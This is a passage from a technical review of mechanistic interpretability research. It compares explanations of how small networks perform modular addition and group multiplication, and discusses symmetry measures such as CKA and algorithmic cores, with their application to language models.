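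In general, the two procedures give an answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is zero when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

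Zhong and colleagues developed two measures to distinguish the procedures. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings, and is 100% if it responds identically to both. *Distance irrelevance* is 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the difference $a-b$, and near 1 if the difference has little effect.

| | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
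|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity is separate from the fact that $a+b = b+a$, which holds for both procedures. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other point is, so the two gradients usually differ. In the Pizza, only the average matters, so moving either point has the same effect. Any network that starts by averaging its inputs also has symmetric gradients, whatever it computes next, so symmetric gradients rule out the Clock but don't show that the network uses the Pizza.

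The scores are more specific evidence. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, so even the wrong formula can fit fairly well.

Unlike the earlier pair of two-layer models, the Clock and the Pizza score answers differently, so gradients can help tell them apart.

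Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers with attention between these two extremes. Those with little attention mostly learned the Pizza, and as attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly abruptly to the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may combine the two, with different circles following different procedures.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the procedures these networks used.

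### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalizes the Clock to other groups. Its main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product $xy$ means rearranging the objects according to $y$ and then $x$. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

The generalization relies on *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every member of the group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the members:

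$$\rho(x)\,\rho(y) = \rho(xy).$$

For addition modulo $n$, $\rho(a)$ can be the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle $wa$. Its entries are the cosines and sines in the network of Nanda and colleagues, and multiplying two such matrices gives the trigonometric identities.

Rearrangements of five objects can be represented by 5×5 permutation matrices. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional *standard representation*. The *sign representation* assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations in total.

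According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. Its embeddings turn $x$ and $y$ into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Its neurons multiply these to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. Its output layer gives each possible answer $z$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace of a permutation matrix counts the objects that stay in place. With the standard representation, the score of $z$ is therefore the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same position, minus one. The correct answer gets 4. Two different rearrangements can agree on at most three objects, so every other answer gets at most 2.

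The main network is a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. Its embeddings use only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the standard representation and one for the sign representation. In the hidden layer, 119 neurons work with the standard representation, seven work with the sign representation, and two are always off. The scores that the three steps predict explain 84.8% of the variance in the actual scores, and removing the remainder leaves the loss unchanged.

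Any list of 120 numbers, one per group element, is a sum of parts from the seven irreducible representations. The symmetry guarantees that we can describe the embeddings this way, just as it accounted for much of the block pattern in the in-context classifiers. The finding is that training used only two of the seven.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on seven groups, including addition modulo 113 and rearrangements of six objects. They report that the networks followed the same general procedure throughout, but which representations they learned varied from run to run. The researchers were puzzled that networks trained on $S_5$ learned the standard four-dimensional representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, which is also four-dimensional.

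The explanation doesn't fully cover the second step, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $4 \times 4$ matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, and ReLU neurons don't multiply. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how the neurons could do it for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. For the standard representation, they showed that the neurons' activity contains $\rho(xy)$ and that removing it raises the loss from almost zero to 7.55. But $\rho(xy)$ accounts for only 11% of the variance in those neurons, and the paper doesn't explain how the neurons produce it.

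### Sorting by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of multilayer perceptron, without attention, on rearrangements of five and six objects. They concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices.

Their explanation uses *subgroups*, which are groups inside a group. The 24 members of $S_5$ that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them still leaves it in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a *coset*. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5 form a coset. In addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, and its other cosets are {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

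A neuron can test whether a product belongs to a coset without computing the product. Suppose $y$ moves object 1 to position $p$, and $x$ moves whatever is in position $q$ to position 5. The product $xy$ then sends object 1 to position 5 exactly when $p = q$. In an example from Stander and colleagues, a neuron assigns the values $v = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$ to the five positions. It adds $v_q$ from the embedding of $x$ to $-v_p$ from the embedding of $y$, so the sum is zero only when $p = q$.

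If $q = 2$ and $p = 4$, the sum is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires. This is evidence that $xy$ does not send object 1 to position 5, so the output layer lowers the scores of all answers that do. If $q = 4$ and $p = 2$, the sum is −4, and ReLU turns it into zero, the same output as when the positions match. Another neuron with the opposite signs can detect this mismatch. With five objects and five positions there are 25 such tests, and together they identify every product.

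Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 of $S_6$ for the one that best fits each neuron. In 228 networks, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most were almost constant on each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on $S_5$.

They then tested the explanation with interventions on those 128 networks:

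| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of only one input | 0% |
| Exchange the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ | 1% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

These results all agree with the coset account. Reversing both signs keeps the sum at zero when the positions match, while reversing only one stops the terms from cancelling. Switching to the absolute value lets a single neuron detect every mismatch, and the loss fell after this change. Stander and colleagues argue that an explanation based on matrix multiplication wouldn't predict this improvement.

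They also argue that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits cosets equally well. The permutations $xy$ and $z$ share the coset "sends object 1 to position 5" if both send object 1 there. The number of cosets of this kind that they share is therefore the number of objects they send to the same position, which equals the score from the standard representation plus one. So we can't tell from matching scores whether the network multiplied matrices or counted cosets.

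Stander and colleagues found no evidence of representation matrices in the embeddings, except for the sign representation, and could not find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Both teams studied the same architecture on the same task.

### One set of values for all neurons

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both explanations described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. They studied the same one-hidden-layer networks, again without attention, and focused on $S_5$.

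The coset account leaves the choice of the values $v$ open. They have to cancel when the positions match, but many choices do this, and some would make the sum almost zero for other pairs too. It also says little about the output weights beyond requiring lower values inside the coset than outside it. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks, all 25 tests share a single set of values. For the standard representation, each answer $z$ then loses

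$$\mathrm{penalty}(z) = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{x^{-1}z(j)} - v_{y(j)}\big)$$

from its score, up to a constant factor and an amount that all answers have in common. Here $y(j)$ is the position to which $y$ sends object $j$, and $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$.

This formula explains why the network is always right, even with only one neuron for each test. If $z = xy$, then $x^{-1}z = y$, so every term is zero. If $z$ is wrong, the two lists of values contain the same five numbers in different orders. Their differences sum to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive and the answer gets a penalty. This argument requires the five values to be distinct and shared by all neurons. If each neuron had its own values, a wrong answer could get no penalty and tie with the correct one.

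We can check this with three objects and the values (1, 0, −1). Let $y$ swap the first two positions and $x$ the last two. The values for $y$ are (0, 1, −1). If $z$ leaves everything in place, its values are (1, −1, 0), which differ from those for $y$ by (1, −2, 1), so the penalty is 2. Of the six possible answers, the correct product has a penalty of 0, two others have 1, and three have 2.

The values $v$ also connect the neurons to the standard representation, whose matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each value is the position of one of these vectors along a common direction. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a *$\rho$-set*. For four objects, the vectors they extracted from a trained network form the corners of a tetrahedron. They prove that a neuron's weights for one input come from a $\rho$-set exactly when the weights fit both earlier descriptions,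 belonging to one irreducible representation and being constant on cosets.

This also solves the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard representation has five vectors and requires 25 neurons. The version multiplied by the sign needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons, most of the 128 in Chughtai and colleagues' network.

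The penalty depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the network respects the task's symmetry in both inputs. Training produces this symmetry through the shared values, although the architecture doesn't enforce it, and networks without shared values may not have it.

### From an explanation to a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. Theirs has four steps:

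1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find out by how much its correct answers lead the others. Because of the symmetry, this lead is the same for every pair, so one run of the network is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones, in a way that could change the answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

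A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the third step measures the distance to the real network.

They applied this method to 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| $\rho$-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

For $\rho$-sets, the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the others, so the average combines two very different groups. Many of the failures occurred because the neurons didn't share one set of values or because some of the 25 tests were missing. Networks without shared values also had higher losses and larger weights. In the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

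The representation account did not yield a useful guarantee either, since it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply the matrices. The guarantee of zero for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof and acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions where it left details open. A low guarantee therefore doesn't refute an explanation, though a high one strongly supports it.

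Interventions have the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. The original interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined, even though all of those networks had neurons that belonged to single representations and were constant on cosets. The group's symmetry gave researchers the right terms for describing the neurons, but several procedures fit those terms, and researchers needed interventions and proofs to find out what each explanation had missed.

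### Are the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) returns to modular addition and argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The proposed algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder identifies a coset, and the answer is the number in both cosets.

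For a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, the only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, so there are no nontrivial exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce *approximate cosets*. A neuron that follows a cosine with frequency 11 modulo 66 responds equally to all numbers in a coset, which here is the set of numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, numbers that are six apart get only nearly the same response, because they are neighbors on the neuron's circle. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbors.

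In the common algorithm, a network picks several frequencies, and for each one its neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer. Adding up these responses identifies the correct sum. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the theorem implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies for this modulus.

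McCracken and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza architectures of Zhong and colleagues. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. After they reordered the numbers to give every neuron the same frequency, neurons from a Clock network, a Pizza network and a multilayer perceptron looked alike.

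Some similarity between neurons is to be expected. A cosine is positive on half of its circle, so any neuron that follows a single cosine responds to a run of neighbors. The irreducible representations of this group also consist of cosines. The growth in the number of frequencies is more informative, because the symmetry alone would allow a network to use one frequency or all of them.

As with the sorting methods, whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on the purpose of the comparison. The description they share works well for explaining why a handful of frequencies is enough, but it would not help someone predict which sums a damaged network gets wrong. With a single circle left, the Pizza fails on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on it, while the Clock's accuracy does not depend on the distance between them.

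## Larger models and approximate symmetry

In the transformers that Lutz and colleagues study, every column of a token stands for a feature or a class. Language models have additional components and process text, which has no such columns. Lutz and colleagues expect many practical applications to have similar symmetries, but leave identifying them to future research.

### Adding the missing components

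Multilayer perceptrons are compatible with permutations, but symmetry can require many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of features and applies a function such as ReLU. If a unit gives feature 1 a weight of 2 and the other six features a weight of 1, a symmetric layer generally needs seven such units, one for each feature that could get the larger weight. If a unit has seven different weights, the layer needs 5,040 units. Random permutations would therefore push a small perceptron toward very simple units. Exact rotation symmetry is even more restrictive, because a ReLU network with finitely many units computes a function made of flat pieces, and the only such functions compatible with every rotation of the features multiply them all by the same number.

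Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Reordering the coordinates changes neither number, so this step respects permutations. Most versions then multiply each coordinate by its own trained number, and symmetry requires these numbers to be equal across all features and equal across all classes. Subtracting the average doesn't respect rotations, because it removes only the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

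With multiple attention heads, a layer can be symmetric even if no single head is. Suppose one head compares points by their first feature, another compares them by their second, and both copy labels in the same way. Swapping the two features exchanges the heads' outputs, so their sum stays the same. A permutation shared by all heads would allow this arrangement, although each head's heat map would look irregular. Using a separate permutation for each head would discourage it. The choice between the two could affect which procedure the model learns.

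Learned embeddings are the biggest obstacle. GPT-2 Small turns each token into 768 numbers, and training determines what each coordinate means. We can reorder the coordinates without changing the model's output if we reorder the weights to match, but this is a symmetry of the parameters, not the task, because nothing about language makes coordinates 5 and 6 interchangeable. If every layer had to commute with all permutations of the 768 coordinates, the 589,824 entries of each weight product would be determined by just two numbers, too few to learn language. To enforce a symmetry of the task, such as exchanging two class names, researchers would first have to know how it changes the 768 numbers.

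### Label words that already have a meaning

Natural data also weaken the symmetries. In a table of patients, ages and blood pressures have different distributions, so a prompt with the two columns swapped is less likely than the original.

Class names have a similar problem. Suppose a prompt labels "The food was wonderful" as "positive" and "The service was terrible" as "negative", then asks for the label of "A delightful evening", which is "positive". If we swap the two labels in the examples, a classifier that treats class names as arbitrary should answer "negative" with the same confidence. But a language model has already learned from its training text that "positive" goes with praise.

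Suppose, for illustration, that this prior knowledge adds 3 to the log-odds of "positive" (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of "negative"), and the examples add 2 to the log-odds of whichever word they attach to praise. The original prompt gives log-odds of 3 + 2 = 5, or a probability of 99.3% for "positive". Exchanging the two words gives log-odds of 3 − 2 = 1, so "positive" still gets 73%, whereas exact symmetry would require 99.3% for "negative". More examples could outweigh the prior knowledge, but the two predictions would still not be exactly symmetric.

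This asymmetry may be justified. People rarely label praise as "negative", so the prompt with exchanged labels is much less likely than the original, whereas both versions are equally likely in the synthetic task. Forcing a language model to treat them alike would discard useful knowledge. Neutral names such as "A" and "B" reduce the problem, but they aren't fully interchangeable either, since A usually comes first in a list.

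### The order of the examples

Reordering the examples doesn't affect the small transformers, because their context examples attend to one another in both directions. But most language models use a causal mask, which allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the examples come in the order 1, 2, 3, the state of example 3 can include information from the other two, but the state of example 1 can't, and reversing the order swaps their roles.

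With a single attention layer, the mask alone would not make the query's prediction depend on the order of the examples, because the query would attend to the same unprocessed examples whatever their order. From the second layer on, the query attends to states that already depend on the order. Positional encodings, which add information about each token's position, can break the symmetry even in one layer.

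A causal mask would also change the extracted recursion. The first example would attend only to itself, so each layer would multiply its features by $1+\alpha'$ without changing their direction. The last example would move toward a weighted average of all the examples. The update rule would therefore have to depend on each example's position.

In *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify the causal mask as the root cause of order sensitivity and positional encodings as a further cause. They cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, in which accuracy on SST-2, a two-class set of film-review sentences, ranged from about 90% to 50%, roughly chance level, depending on the order of the examples. This result shows how severe the effect could be in models of that time, but not how large it is in current ones.

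Removing the mask creates a problem in training. A causal model learns from every example in a prompt by predicting its label from the examples before it. If all examples attend to one another, an example's own label can leak into its prediction, which makes the task trivial. Encoding each example separately prevents the leak, but then each encoding contains no information from the other examples. Fang and colleagues find that earlier order-independent methods often do worse than ordinary causal models, which they attribute to these two weaknesses.

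Their remedy, InvICL, represents each example using all the others but not its own label. An attention mask allows this for all examples in a single pass. InvICL outperformed the earlier order-independent methods and did better than the causal baseline on most synthetic and real tasks. Lutz and colleagues avoid the leak more simply, by training the model to predict only the query's label, which is not in the prompt. The model then has one prediction to learn from per prompt instead of up to 65.

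InvICL helps build order-independent models, but it doesn't explain how an existing causal model works. For an existing model, one can shuffle the examples and measure how much its answers vary.

### Detecting symmetry in unknown coordinates

The doubling network showed that a layer can respect a symmetry through a hidden rule other than a plain permutation. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) test for such symmetry without first finding the rule.

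If a layer is equivariant, its states for an input and for the transformed input must determine each other. Normalized mutual information is 1 if two quantities determine each other and 0 if they are independent, so any value below 1 rules out equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues computed it for two image filters on all 65,536 black-and-white 4 × 4-pixel images. The Laplacian filter, which treats horizontal and vertical changes in brightness alike, scored 1 for every rotation by a multiple of 90°. The Sobel-X filter, which responds to changes from left to right, scored 0.195 for a quarter turn and 1 for a half turn. A half turn reverses the sign of the Sobel-X filter's output, and the test gave the correct result without anyone specifying this change.

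Equivariance requires a score of 1, but a score of 1 does not guarantee equivariance under any particular rule. A layer that gives every input a different state scores 1 whatever it computes, because each state then identifies its input. Very flexible alignment maps between a network and an algorithm cause the same problem. The score is also impractical for ordinary activations, which take so many different values that even randomly shuffled pairs appear to determine each other.

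For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA). It measures how similar a layer's states are for each pair of inputs and compares those similarities with the ones for the transformed inputs. If the hidden rule is a rotation, a reflection or a permutation, all dot products stay the same and CKA is 1. CKA would therefore reveal a symmetric layer that works in rotated coordinates, the possibility that worries Lutz and colleagues.

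A low CKA is harder to interpret. For example, the doubling layer follows the rule $(u, v) \mapsto (2v, u/2)$, which is not one of these three. If the two inputs are independent and equally variable, the standard linear CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47, even though the layer is equivariant. In one of Schlesinger and colleagues' tests, an exactly equivariant representation that included squared terms scored 0.74, while a control without the symmetry scored 0.007. CKA can therefore separate clear cases, but it doesn't directly measure how symmetric a layer is.

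The equivariance score from *SEIS* has a similar problem. It fell with depth in ordinary image classifiers, but it also drops for networks with built-in symmetry if rotations mix their channels, so some of the fall with depth may come from the measure itself.

On image and point-cloud tasks, Schlesinger and colleagues found that data augmentation usually makes hidden states more consistent under transformations. One could apply the same test to the unconstrained in-context classifier by permuting the features in its prompts. The skip connection carries the original features forward, and these alone would keep CKA high, so it would be better to apply CKA to what each layer adds.

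### Sparse autoencoders for symmetric data

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents a recognizable concept. But the same object in four orientations can produce four different activations, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder may use four directions for one concept.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the concept from its orientation. They train the autoencoder to give an image and its rotated copies the same code. Separately, they fit a matrix $M$ that predicts how a quarter turn changes the activations, so that $M^2$ corresponds to a half turn. The table shows how well this matrix predicts the activations for rotated images, measured by $R^2$:

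| Network and data | Assuming that rotation changes nothing | With the fitted matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Multilayer perceptron, simple shapes | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The first convolutional network provides the clearest evidence for a linear rule. The vision transformer's activations for shapes hardly change under rotation, so its high score mostly reflects invariance.

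Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers to predict properties of the images from the autoencoders' output. Classifiers were more accurate with equivariant autoencoders than with ordinary ones on all three datasets, although the equivariant autoencoders often reconstructed the activations less well. The correct class of a galaxy or blood cell doesn't depend on its orientation, which gives an advantage to a code that ignores orientation. But in a toy model with known features, the equivariant autoencoders also recovered those features better when there were many of them, again with larger reconstruction errors. So a closer numerical fit isn't always a better explanation, and this also applies to the $R^2$ of the extracted recursion.

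The same idea could help with in-context classification. One could swap two features in many prompts and fit a matrix $M$ to the change this causes in each layer of the unconstrained model. Swapping twice restores the prompt, so one can check the fit by testing whether $M^2$ leaves the activations unchanged, as it should. In a language model, one could swap the words "positive" and "negative" instead. Erdogan and Lucic tested their method only on toy data and images, so it is unclear whether swapping words has a similarly simple effect.

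### Attention matrices that equal their transpose

Research on language models also uses "symmetry" for a property of $W_{QK}$ that has nothing to do with renaming features or classes. If this matrix equals its transpose, then

$$z_i W_{QK} z_j^\top = z_j W_{QK} z_i^\top,$$

so token $i$ gives token $j$ the same score as $j$ gives $i$. Saponati and colleagues, who trace this property to bidirectional training (where a model can use context on both sides of a token), also show that autoregressive training, where a model predicts each token from earlier ones, produces directional matrices instead. They confirmed this in several families of transformers, including ModernBERT, GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, and with text, images and audio. Starting from symmetric matrices also improved encoder-only models on language tasks.

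Neither kind of symmetry implies the other. For example,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

equals its transpose, but swapping the two coordinates exchanges the 2 and the 3. Conversely, the six-number family that commutes with permutations includes matrices with $e = 1$ and $f = 0$, which don't equal their transpose. The block pattern of Lutz and colleagues has both properties.

Transpose symmetry is easier to look for in a language model because any rotation of the hidden coordinates preserves it. But finding it would not show that the model treats classes or features alike.

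### What independently trained models share

Tests of equivariance start with a symmetry that the researcher specifies. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, instead looks for what independently trained models have in common. The method finds directions in a layer's activations that both vary between inputs and affect the output. Let the rows of $H$ hold the activations for many inputs, with their average subtracted, and let $J$ hold the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to the activations. A singular value decomposition,

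$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

ranks directions by the two properties combined. The first $r$ columns of $U$, multiplied by $H^\top$, span the algorithmic core. A direction ranks low if it varies a lot without affecting the answer, or if it could affect the answer but hardly varies.

Schiffman then tests the core with causal interventions. The core is sufficient if the model still performs well when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance. Schiffman also flips the activations along the core's directions to see whether the answer reverses.

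The simplest experiment used three one-layer transformers that predict the next state of a random process with four states. In each model, a core of 3 of the 64 dimensions was enough for this task. Accuracy was 74.8% with only the core and between 23.7% and 26.1% without it, where chance is 25%. The three models' cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but linear maps could align their contents closely.

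Schiffman also fitted a matrix to the changes in each core from one step to the next. Its eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates, closely matched those of the random process. This is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because any three-dimensional core would produce these eigenvalues if it gave each of the four states its own point and the points weren't all in one plane. The match shows that the core represents the current state, but reveals little about how the model computes it.

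A similar limit applies to modular addition. Schiffman found that cores with rotations form when the networks begin to generalize. But the fitted rotations describe activations averaged over input pairs with the same sum, and this averaging largely removes the factor that distinguishes the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm. Both algorithms should therefore produce cores with rotations.

Schiffman also studied six language models, none of them trained to follow instructions. One task was to choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". In every model, a single direction was enough. The scores below give the probability that a model favors plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal:

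| Model | Unchanged | Only the core | Without the core | With the core flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

A model with no information about the subject's grammatical number would score 0.5. Removing the core lowers the scores well below that, so the remaining directions must push the model toward the wrong verb. A likely cause is the second noun, such as "cabinets", which has the opposite number from the subject. The core is also close to the difference between the average activations for plural and singular subjects, a direction found by a simpler method.

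The other language task, which Sun and Toneva also used, was to complete sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Schiffman needed cores at two places, the repeated name and the end of the prompt, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. On new sentences and names, keeping only these cores gave scores above 0.99, flipping either one reversed the answer, and removing both reduced the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69. On average, a linear map from the first core to the second predicted 77% of the second's response to a change in the first. A map transferred from another model predicted 60%.

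These results suggest that the six models pass similar information between the two places. They don't show that the models produce it by the same steps, because different attention heads could do the same job. Sun and Toneva found clear differences between the internal states of GPT-2 and Pythia models on this task, but Schiffman did not test Pythia. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control are "an incomplete vocabulary for describing mechanism".

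### Applying these methods to a deployed model

Layerwise enforcement acts during training, so nobody can apply it to a finished model. It could only show how a separately trained model solves the same task. The other methods work on existing models but need different kinds of access:

| Method | Access needed | What it could show | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder examples or rename classes | Outputs | How far the predictions depart from symmetry | Whether the internal steps are symmetric |
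| CKA, as used by Schlesinger and colleagues | Activations | Which layers could be symmetric in rotated coordinates | Language models and in-context classifiers |
| Fitted matrices, as used by Erdogan and Lucic | Activations | Whether a symmetry has a fixed linear effect inside the model | Exchanges of words or classes |
| Algorithmic cores | Activations, gradients and interventions | Which directions control an answer, and whether other models share them | In-context classification and instruction-tuned models |

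A useful next step would be to give several open language models the synthetic classification task as text, with points written as lists of numbers and classes named "A", "B" and "C". Researchers could measure how symmetric the predictions are by permuting the features and exchanging the class names. They could then extract cores at the query and test whether changing the label of one example affects the cores as the extracted recursion predicts. None of these studies includes this experiment, so there is no direct evidence yet that the recursion describes in-context classification in a language model.
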